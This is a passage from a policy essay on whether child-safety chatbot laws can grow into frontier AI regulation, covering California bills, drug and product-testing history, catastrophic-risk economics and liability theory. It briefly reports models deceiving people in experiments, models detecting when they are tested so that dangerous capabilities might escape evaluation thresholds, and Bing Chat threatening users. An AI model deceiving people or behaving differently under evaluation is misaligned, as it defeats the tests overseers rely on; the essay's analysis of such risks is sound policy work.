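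The clause reads "Like drugs, chatbots must undergo pre-deployment testing", and the tests would look for increased suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness, escalating crises and "other known harms". It applies to chatbots for adults as well as children. The word "known" fits poorly with testing for catastrophes that haven't happened, which the Declaration covers in separate clauses. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before *development* if their controllability was in doubt, and nobody could develop superintelligence until FLI's two conditions were met. So the Declaration proposes frontier rules directly rather than relying on chatbot tests to grow into them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill for states, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), would require tests only for dangers to children.

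The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. In its *New Poll* (2026), 74% agreed that chatbots should undergo safety testing before release for "increased suicidal ideation, worsening mental health, and other known harms". The statement shown to respondents compared this with drug testing.

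The same poll weakens Tegmark's reason for starting with children. If its numbers are right, frontier rules are about as popular as chatbot testing. In the poll, 77% agreed that highly autonomous AI should need review before development, and 83% wanted an off-switch for powerful systems. 69% supported FLI's conditional prohibition on superintelligence, while 9% opposed it.

These poll results may not mean much. FLI wrote the statements, which sound responsible and don't mention drawbacks. It also asked respondents to choose between two visions of AI. In one, AI serves people, children are protected and companies are accountable. In the other, AI moves fast, governments avoid heavy rules and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%, which is not surprising. Agreement also doesn't show how much people care about an issue. A legislator may hear from worried parents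 about chatbots every week and never hear about model weights. If so, Tegmark could be right about what is winnable even if both ideas poll well.

Tegmark gave the Canadian committee a higher figure, saying that about 95% of Republicans and Democrats agree that child-safety rules have to happen. Transformer reports that 90% of Americans want Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the technology industry's growth, and that 78% of the British public want safety checks on AI products before children can use them. The British question is closer to Tegmark's proposal, since legislators can't infer from a preference for children over growth whether to require a test, or which one.

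### How AB 1064 lost its audit

California came close to building the kind of testing system Aguirre says is missing. In February 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored. In *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025), her office promised evaluations before and after release, a public registry, incident reports and regular independent audits.

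The April version would have set up a nine-member state board to sort AI products into four levels of risk by weighing foreseeable harms to children against benefits. Companies would have had to keep children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably manipulate them into harmful behaviour or foster a harmful attachment. Developers would have had to assess "high-risk" products, such as software that decides which school admits a child, before and after release. Independent audits would have begun after July 2028. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes the scheme as modelled on the European Union's AI Act.

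The bill defined harm as a significant negative impact on a child's health, safety, privacy, education or access to essential services. A determined board might have used that definition to address bioweapons, by arguing that a popular chatbot able to help with a pathogen endangers children's health along with everyone else's. It would have had a much harder time regulating a model that a developer used only internally, because the bill covered products that children were likely to use, that processed their data or that someone applied to them.

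The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 12 in June, but little of this scheme remained by September. Amendments on 5 September removed its whistleblower protections and its limits on training AI with children's data, and confined the bill to companion chatbots, according to the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). The bill's supporters said Bauer-Kahan had accepted a narrower bill because of the state's budget problems. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) adds that the Senate had removed provisions that drew opposition.

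The legislature finally passed a prohibition on companies offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, having sexually explicit conversations, or putting flattery ahead of facts or the child's safety. The prohibition was closer to frontier testing than the audits had been in one respect, because it depended on what a chatbot could do, whether or not it had done it.

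But a general-purpose model can do a great many things. Industry opponents pointed out that such a model could foreseeably give ordinary weight-loss tips to a teenager with an undisclosed eating disorder. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that critics also complained the bill would make companies and regulators decide what is factually accurate. Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, writing that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these tools.

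Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blames the bill's failure on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The lobbying was real, but the bill also had a drafting problem. That problem would be worse for frontier risks, because almost any highly capable model could foreseeably help someone do something terrible. SB 53 avoids this problem by letting developers set their own thresholds.

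The dispute then moved to ballot initiatives, which Californians vote on directly. Common Sense Media proposed one and OpenAI proposed another. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064. Each initiative provided that whichever got more "yes" votes would win. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's initiative largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems. On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) called the country's most comprehensive effort on AI safety for young people.

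The merged initiative brought back independent audits, which would assess risks to minors and be sent to the state's Attorney General, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. It did not include weapons among the risks to be audited. Other child-safety groups still disliked the deal. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had supported the April version of AB 1064, was among those who thought the measure would shield technology companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. In March a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center urged OpenAI to withdraw the initiative fully. EPIC (2026) objected that the initiative's protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue.

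California's legislature enacted child-safety audits in Adam's Law, about 19 months after Bauer-Kahan's first draft. The audits will not begin until 2029. Newsom had signed SB 53, which imposes duties concerning weapons and loss of control, almost a year before Adam's Law, so California's frontier rules did not need a child-safety test as a precedent.

### What drug testing spread to

The history of drug regulation offers a check on Tegmark's comparison with medicines. In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing whether the solvent was poisonous. It was, and about a hundred people died, many of them children. Selling an unsafe drug broke no federal law, so officials could seize the medicine only because it was mislabelled. The company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and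 it did not.

The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. A broader food and drug bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933, and the deaths helped it pass. The act also brought cosmetics and medical devices under federal supervision, but their makers did not have to prove safety before sale. Most cosmetics still need no approval, but Congress began requiring proof of safety for the riskiest devices in 1976, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had injured many women.

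Tegmark's favourite example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, but he gets its history wrong. He told the Canadian committee that the drug had injured more than 100,000 babies in North America while the industry was unregulated, and that this led to the creation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Common estimates are closer to 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were American, because the FDA already existed and had not approved the drug for sale at the time. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking the company for better evidence of safety.

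The true story supports his argument better than his own version does. Congress wrote the 1938 law after a poisoning, and Kelsey used it to hold back a drug with a different danger. Because the law imposed a broad duty to show safety, it worked against a hazard that legislators had not considered.

The thalidomide disaster also helped to pass rules that were not needed to stop the drug. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, largely over prices, and his bill was in trouble until news of the birth defects revived it. The resulting 1962 amendments required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide's danger had nothing to do with whether it worked as a sedative. They also gave the FDA more control over experiments on patients, because American doctors had handed out thalidomide in the name of research. That moved regulation to an earlier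 stage of drug development, as frontier rules do for AI. Still, the new duties fell on the same drug companies and protected the people who took their products.

Drug testing has expanded to cover at least one hazard to people who never took the drug. When farmers give antibiotics to chickens, bacteria in the birds can become resistant and then infect humans. In 2003 the FDA set out how makers of animal antibiotics should assess this risk before approval, and in 2005 it withdrew an antibiotic from use in poultry because of this risk. The agency did not need a new statute because the law already required animal drugs to be safe, and defined safety in terms of human as well as animal health.

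This is a better precedent for Tegmark's argument than thalidomide. It depended on a broad legal definition of safety and an agency with the power to apply that definition to something new. Adam's Law leaves less room to cover new risks, because its assessments are for listed harms, most of them to children. The GUARD Act leaves almost none, because it limits the Attorney General's regulations.

Ball sees this breadth as the danger. In his debate with Tegmark, he accepted that catastrophic risks can justify policy beyond lawsuits, but he doubted that democratic politics would keep an AI regulator's remit narrow. He argued that AI affects so many trades that people would press the regulator to prevent job losses too, and that established businesses could use the regulator as a "cudgel" against technological change. Tegmark and Ball make similar predictions about how a testing law would develop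 but disagree about whether to welcome it. Legislators could reassure Ball by naming the harms that a regulator may consider, but they would have to amend the law for each new harm.

### Toys, batteries and car seats

Testing of children's products has not spread as far. In 2007 Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 then required independent laboratories to test products made for children aged 12 or under. Congress also limited phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, and created a public database of complaints about all kinds of consumer products, but the independent testing requirement stayed limited to children's products. In 2011, after complaints about the cost, Congress narrowed the requirement by exempting ordinary books and easing the burden on small manufacturers.

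Congress did later extend one toy requirement to other goods, but only after another child died from a known hazard. Toys already needed battery compartments that a small child could not easily open. In 2020 a Texas toddler, Reese Hamsmith, died after swallowing a button battery from a remote control. Two years later Congress passed Reese's Law, which applied a similar rule to household products generally.

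Safety testing for car seats, Weiss's example, developed even more slowly. American manufacturers certify their own seats, so no official has to approve a seat before parents can buy it. For decades the crash test that seats had to pass simulated only a frontal collision. In 2000 Congress told regulators to consider side impacts, and they issued a side-impact standard in 2022.

These laws spread most readily to other ways the same products could hurt their users. Congress expanded them fastest in the same act that followed a disaster, when it had public attention and other proposals ready. Later additions often took decades or came only after there were new victims. That timing is a serious problem for FLI. Aguirre told the Canadian committee that AI could do any cognitive task a human can within one to five years. If child-safety tests take as long to cover loss of control as crash tests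 took to cover side impacts, they will come far too late by his own estimate. History better supports putting frontier duties into the first child-safety bill, as the Tennessee bill that NetChoice opposed tried to do, than adding them later.

### Allies who would do it differently

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, wants to use concern about children to support broader AI regulation, and he thinks narrow laws could waste that concern. In *AI & Child Safety*, he argued that AI companies have an incentive to offer age checks and children's modes because they expect the pressure for regulation to disappear afterwards. He was writing soon after the Raine family sued OpenAI, when the company had just announced age detection and parental controls.

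He expects such fixes to fail in any case. Teenagers lie about their age, pester their parents for adult accounts or move to services with fewer safeguards. When Britain's Online Safety Act introduced age checks, downloads of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, rose sharply. Companies could benefit even from a rule that didn't work, because after the next death they could blame the child, the parents or the school for getting round it.

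This is a stronger objection to age checks than to safety tests. A test can lead a company to change the chatbot itself, and a teenager can't undo that change by entering a false birthday. But if the company tests only its children's version, the problem in Leicht's story remains for any teenager who gets access to the adult one.

His fear about momentum looks too pessimistic so far, at least in California. SB 243, which required disclosures and suicide protocols, was fairly narrow, but within a year the state had added the risk assessments and audits of Adam's Law. New York and Illinois passed frontier laws over roughly the same period, so child safety did not crowd them out. But the pressure in California produced a longer child-safety law, not a test for weapons. Weiss makes the more modest claim that the children's campaign "has caused safety to become a conversation in AI", where people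 had talked mostly about beating China. He may be right, though it is hard to know whether the frontier laws would have passed without the campaign.

Leicht's own alternative also does not extend to weapons or stolen weights. He wants rules for persuasive AI systems, covering how they treat all users. Governments would set the aims and license private regulators to work out the methods. He recommends this arrangement for near-term harms rather than long-term risks. He also warns that evaluators are too few and too poorly equipped to carry out legally required tests quickly and thoroughly. Aguirre would say that this will not change until a law creates demand for evaluators. Leicht worries that a law passed before they are ready will reward companies for training their models to pass easy tests.

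Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, would instead start with federal requirements for transparency and audits of frontier companies' safety and security practices, with risks to children as one part of that framework. He told Transformer that he is glad policymakers take child safety seriously but fears "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Starting with the broader framework makes practical sense, because an auditor who examines how a company manages risk can ask about both its suicide protocol and how it protects its model weights, while an evaluator hired to test a children's chatbot has no reason to inspect the servers.

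Careful drafting can reduce some of the duplication that Brundage fears. The April version of AB 1064 excused companies from its risk assessment if another California law already required one that was at least as strict. A federal law could also replace differing state rules, but it would not necessarily cover both child-safety and frontier risks. The SAFE KIDS Act, a Senate proposal from June 2026, would make chatbot providers assess risks to children before launch, before major updates and every year, according to *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (2026), from Senator Curtis's office. Companies would then have one national schedule for assessing their chatbots' risks to children, but a separate law would still be needed for risks such as pathogens.

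## The view that frontier precautions need their own justification

A law about pathogens or stolen weights would need its own reasons, and people who hold the third view think there are good ones that have little to do with children. They mainly argue that some dangers are too severe for society to learn about by experiencing them. If a single accident could kill millions of people or do irreversible damage, a legislature that waits for victims will act too late to prevent the worst harm.

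### Harms that leave no second chance

Waiting until people were harmed led California to write better chatbot laws, but the harm was terrible. By the time legislators passed Adam's Law, they knew which children had died, what their families alleged and what SB 243 lacked.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that trial and error fails for existential risks, which he defined as those that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error because those disasters happened many times and left survivors. After an existential disaster, there might be nobody left to learn. Bostrom concluded that such risks call for foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before any damage appears. He also expected markets to provide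 too little prevention, since everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, whoever pays for it.

Bostrom's example of the first man-made existential risk was the first atomic bomb test. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. The physicists checked the danger by calculation, since the only possible experiment was to detonate the bomb.

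Bostrom's argument about extinction covers only part of frontier law, because SB 53 also applies to far smaller disasters. Bostrom counted Chernobyl and Bhopal, both large enough to meet SB 53's threshold, among the disasters that people learn from. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did roughly $10 billion in damage, and governments and companies were able to study it and improve their defences. If an AI model caused something similar, legislatures could respond afterwards, as they usually do, so the case for acting before a disaster of that size has to rest on something other than the risk of extinction.

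Irreversibility can be part of that justification, because some mistakes become permanent long before they hurt anyone. If an intruder copies a model's weights, the developer can't get them back, and the thief can make more copies. Even if the theft harms nobody for a year, the best chance to prevent misuse was before it happened. This is a good reason to secure weights in advance, even if the worst plausible misuse falls far short of extinction. It is a weaker reason to regulate how a company runs a model on its own servers, because the company can change or withdraw that model when something goes wrong, though it can't recall weights it has published for anyone to download.

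### Very small chances of very large losses

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, tried to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He concentrated on asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. In a talk described in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he put a cost on a hypothetical terrorist plague that killed 100 million Americans. Even when the probability was little better than a guess, he relied on the kind of expected-value calculation that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

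Asteroids show why past deaths can be a bad guide to risk. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of Posner's book, reports an estimated average of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year from asteroids of all sizes. Almost all of that average comes from the largest and rarest impacts, so nearly every year has no deaths, and a government that relied on the record would spend nothing on asteroids.

Posner left AI off his main list. According to Parson, he set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat, and more than two decades have since passed.

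In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argued that precautions against worst cases make sense when catastrophe is possible, partly because people and governments tend to do too little. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe, and politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now but its benefits are in the distant future. Sunstein also distinguished risk, where people can estimate probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. City Journal quotes his comparison between a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 200. Both come to 100 expected deaths, and he thinks the first deserves at least as much attention as the second.

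One objection is that tiny probabilities could then justify anything. Suppose a government values each life at $10 million, roughly as American agencies do. Eight billion lives are then worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-ten-billion yearly chance of human extinction has an expected cost of $8 million a year. Anyone who described a frightening enough scenario could claim public money to prevent it. Counting future generations, as Bostrom suggests, makes the problem worse.

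Posner's particle accelerator example drew this kind of ridicule. The fear was that a collision would create a "strangelet", a particle of exotic matter that might convert everything it touched, including the Earth, into the same kind of matter. A writer for The Harvard Crimson mocked a calculation that implied 600 expected deaths, equivalent to a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone in a world of six billion people. The writer then asked Harvard's experimental physicists whether Posner was right, and they unanimously said no. One replied, "I don't believe there's any such risk at any particle accelerator."

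The physicists had evidence for their confidence. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. As Parson explains, a team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, used this kind of evidence to put the yearly chance of disaster below 1 in 500 million. A team at Brookhaven, the American laboratory that was building the collider, put its main upper limit at 1 in 500,000, and under other assumptions got limits from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion. Although these limits vary enormously, they came from observation, and later theoretical work strengthened the case that the disaster was impossible.

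A sensible regulator could therefore ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen, with at least one of the steps measured, before imposing an expensive rule. The risk that a model will help beginners with a pathogen meets this standard, since experimenters can measure the help and pathogens are known to kill. The risk of losing control of AI meets it less clearly. Researchers have observed models deceiving people in experiments, but nobody has measured how often such behaviour would lead to a catastrophe.

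The regulator also has to count the risks of the precaution itself. Delaying a model could delay a medical discovery, for example. Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle, that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. It rejects stronger versions because they forbid every option, including the precaution. Bostrom likewise thought that stronger versions easily become simplistic.

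Society also cannot judge each catastrophe on its own. An American Economic Association summary of work by economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck explains that conventional cost-benefit analysis can fail for catastrophes because the risks we already bear affect what we should pay to avoid another. A government that approved every project that looked worthwhile on its own might commit to far more than it could afford. Spending on AI precautions therefore has to compete with spending on vaccines and asteroid tracking.

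Parson found Posner's conclusions about the individual risks persuasive but thought his general framework was thin and unevenly applied. The same seems true of AI. The phrase "catastrophic risk" does little to justify a rule about model weights compared with the facts about how people steal and use them.

### Why a company would do too little on its own

Even if a precaution is worth its cost to society, a company may have no financial reason to take it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained why in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four factors that affect whether governments should rely on lawsuits or regulate safety directly: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

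Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put most of this into a simple formula. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if it happens. Society wants the company to minimise the total cost:

*x* + *p(x)h*

But a company with assets *y*, and a probability *q* of being sued after an accident, minimises something else:

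*x* + *p(x)q* min(*h*, *y*)

The last term means the company cannot lose more than it has. If *h* is much larger than *y*, the company will behave as though the accident were much smaller than it is.

Suppose a frontier developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. It has $100 billion in assets, and victims would certainly sue and win. A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve the risk.

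| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Company's expected liability | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

If the company takes the precaution, society gains a net $200 million each year, but the company has a net loss of $250 million. The company would need $600 billion in assets before the threat of lawsuits made the precaution worth paying for.

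These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that negligence gives a stronger incentive, because a careful company avoids liability entirely. In the example, the precaution would then save the company all $100 million of its expected liability. That saving is still too small to justify the precaution, though the assets the company would need fall to $300 billion.

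Insurance doesn't easily solve the problem. A fair premium for the full $1 trillion would be $1 billion a year, and $900 million of that would cover losses the company could never have paid. Shavell argues that a company in this position will buy too little insurance or none. Shavell (2005) examined a different remedy, which is to require a minimum level of assets for anyone engaging in a dangerous activity. A minimum of $1 trillion would shut down nearly every AI company, so that remedy works better for smaller harms.

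The 0.1% figure is invented, and the precaution's value depends on it. The precaution is worth $300 million to society only if the yearly chance of disaster is above 0.06%, and to the company, under strict liability, only if it is above 0.6%. Between those figures, society should want the precaution and the company should refuse it. Shavell's argument explains why that gap exists, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether the real probability falls inside the gap. So Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody has a well-grounded estimate of the probability still stands against expensive precautions.

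Real companies can be more or less able to pay for the harm they cause than this one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) point out that BP could fully compensate victims of its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico only because it was unusually wealthy. Another large firm might have left much of the damage unpaid. They also note that the spill did less environmental harm than the best estimates had predicted, which shows that forecasts of disaster can be too high.

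Character.AI, at the other end of the industry, shows how little money may be left to pay claims. Investors once valued the company at over $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism. In early December, Character.AI said a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The lawsuits may be unrelated to the bankruptcy. But anyone with an unpaid claim against a bankrupt company must compete with its other creditors, and a few large wrongful-death verdicts could together exceed $32 million.

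This part of the argument applies to children as well as catastrophes. A small chatbot operator may be unable to pay damages for even a few deaths, so there is a case for requiring it to take precautions in advance. But Adam's Law gives smaller operators three extra years before their audits begin. Lawsuits give a company like OpenAI, which could pay damages in a case like the Raines', a stronger incentive to take care, but still too weak an incentive to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster.

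Shavell's other factors do not all favour regulation. Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to rely on liability. In his 1983 model, a regulator who can't tell how dangerous each company is sets one standard, so the safest companies take too much care and the most dangerous take too little. Lawsuits also cost nothing until someone is hurt, whereas regulators must pay inspectors every year. Shavell (2012) makes the same point about negligence, which courts examine only after harm. Once people sue, however, the costs are high. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that it costs a dollar or more to deliver each dollar that a victim receives.

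The chance of escaping a lawsuit, however, favors rules made before harm occurs. Investigators might never trace a pathogen to the model that helped design it, or a cyberattack to the model weights used to carry it out. If victims in the example had only a 50% chance of winning, taking the precaution would save even a company with $1 trillion just $250 million under strict liability, so the company would still refuse.

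Shavell usually recommends using both regulation and liability. The government sets a minimum standard, and the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous companies to go beyond it, so the government can often set a lower standard than it would without liability. But when a company's assets are tiny compared with the harm, liability adds nothing and the government has to rely on regulation alone. By this reasoning, a legislature should rely on lawsuits mainly for harms that companies can pay for, and on advance rules for the rest.

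SB 53 is a weak version of such a rule. In Shavell's model, a company can't operate until it meets the standard, but California lets developers write their own standards. The maximum fine of $1 million would barely affect a company deciding purely on money whether to take a $300 million precaution. Developers also care about their reputations, and many of their employees care about safety, but if those motives were reliable, there would be less need for the law. Shavell's analysis supports tougher enforcement than California has.

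### The dispute over evidence

Newsom recruited a group of researchers when he vetoed SB 1047, and they finished their work in June 2025. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) rejected the idea that only observed harms count as evidence. They wrote that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. They wanted policymakers to use historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail.

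Bommasani and colleagues drew some of their evidence from the companies. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Bommasani and colleagues also cited signs that models can often detect when they are being tested, so the danger might be greater than test results suggest. They described current evaluation methods as ad hoc and less rigorous than those in older fields.

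The group used historical cases to argue for acting early. In 1988 a student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Researchers had known about the underlying weaknesses for years, but officials mostly responded to individual incidents. By the time the internet became commercial, it was too late to rebuild its foundations. The report's other main cases are the tobacco and oil companies, which understood the dangers of their products but told the public that the science was uncertain.

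The warnings proved right in all three cases, so the cases are a poor sample for deciding how often to believe warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor's encryption example, in which the government overreacted, would have balanced the sample. The report's argument is stronger when it describes an "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from an international scientific review. Acting early may waste effort on a risk that isn't real, and waiting may leave no time to respond if capabilities increase suddenly.

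*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) goes further and treats missing evidence as a reason to regulate. Companies hold much of the information and often have little reason to publish it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

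Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess risks, documenting security and shutdown procedures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 requires several of these.

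Their opponents ask for stronger evidence first. Casado wants lawmakers to leave existing law alone until they understand the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to what people could already do with other computer systems. Bommasani and colleagues also tell policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but they want laws that would help measure it. In an earlier article, Bommasani, Li and 15 other researchers wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues call that article vague and say that five of its authors had undisclosed industry ties.

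The two groups of researchers are closer than this dispute suggests. Both want governments to gather more evidence, and both see a stronger case for waiting when a rule would commit society to something costly. They differ more over how urgent it is to gather that evidence and how much law is needed to do so. Casper and colleagues also rely on quotations from tobacco and fossil-fuel debates that sound like today's calls for evidence. The resemblance is uncomfortable for the industry, but it doesn't show that the danger is real, because an industry would say much the same things about an imaginary one.

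The distinction between process and substance also doesn't separate cheap rules from expensive ones. A requirement to secure model weights is a process rule under that distinction because it governs how a developer works. Protecting weights from an ordinary thief may be affordable, but protecting them from a foreign intelligence agency could be very expensive and slow down research. The only request about security in the *Pitfalls* list is that companies document it. Missing evidence is a good argument for testing and disclosure, but it doesn't by itself show how much a company should spend on security.

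### If-then commitments

As a compromise, a developer can promise now what it will do if a test later shows a particular danger. The writer Holden Karnofsky described this idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A company might say that *if* a model can guide someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon, *then* the company won't release it without safeguards that reliably block such help. Until a model reaches that point, the company doesn't have to bear the cost of the safeguards.

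Anthropic has acted on a promise of this kind. In February 2025 it reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger protections against helping people make weapons. Bommasani and colleagues report that in May the company added those protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic acted without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous or for anyone to be harmed.

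This approach gives people who want evidence a measurement before a burdensome restriction begins, and it addresses worries about irreversible harm by starting the restriction before anybody dies. The two sides can still disagree about which test result should trigger the restriction. A company that waits for a definite sign of danger will act later than one that acts when it can't rule danger out. If a model can detect that it is being tested, it may never trigger either threshold.

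The safeguards in an if-then commitment also have to be ready in time. A developer can add a filter in weeks but may need years to build security that could stop a determined government. One response is Google's use of alert thresholds, set below the level at which it would consider a model seriously dangerous. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed its alert threshold for cyberattacks. Such warnings give engineers time to prepare, provided capabilities don't jump from one threshold past the next.

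SB 53 makes such promises partly enforceable, but developers can revise their frameworks if they publish and explain the change. A state that wanted firmer commitments would have to set some of the thresholds itself, which would require expertise that Shavell expects companies to have and regulators to lack.

### Recombinant DNA and nuclear power

Governments have made rules for new technologies before civilian victims appeared. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg and other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause certain kinds of experiments.

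About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and prohibited a few experiments. NIH enforced the guidelines mainly through its grants, so private companies did not have to comply.

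No one had fallen ill from recombinant DNA, so the scientists relied on what they knew about tumour viruses, infections among laboratory workers and the ability of bacteria to exchange genes. They could describe how an accident might happen, but they had little idea how likely it was.

The guidelines made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-security military laboratory in England, where it cloned the rat gene by mistake. By then, scientists were gathering better evidence about the risks. Researchers at NIH gave mice bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

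Someone who wants proof of harm can reasonably call this a false alarm. It did fairly little harm, because NIH could loosen its guidelines without an act of Congress and scientists had a strong interest in showing that it should. Frontier developers have the same interest. But NIH could direct research because it funded it. Frontier developers spend private money and compete with one another, so a voluntary pause would be much harder to maintain.

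Advance rules for nuclear power had a firmer basis. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, but only with a federal licence. No member of the public had died in an accident at an American commercial plant, because the first ones did not open until 1957. But lawmakers knew that radiation had killed people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, poisoned women who painted watch dials with radium, and killed two physicists in laboratory accidents at Los Alamos. In 1954 engineers in Idaho deliberately destroyed a small reactor to see what would happen. National security was another reason for federal control, as it was for some measures on frontier AI in 2026.

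Early estimates of the harm from a severe reactor accident came from calculation because experience could not provide them. In 1957 a government study estimated that such an accident at a large reactor near a city could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion in property damage. It described an accident of this kind as very unlikely but did not endorse any exact probability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year, partly because companies would not build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. The act limited liability for an accident to $560 million, or 8% of the study's highest estimate of property damage.

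Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, propose a similar exchange for AI, in which developers would get a liability cap if a federal body certified their safety practices. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself. The economist Anthony Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, argues that investors make good choices about risky projects when they face the full consequences. A liability cap therefore makes sense only if the licence or certificate is strict enough to replace the incentive that the cap removes.

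Nuclear licensing did not always meet that standard. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission approved construction of an experimental reactor near Detroit despite its safety advisers' doubts. Part of the core melted ten years later, without harming the public. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated those roles in 1974. Critics argue that later regulation was too strict, making nuclear plants so expensive that utilities burned more coal, whose pollution killed people every year.

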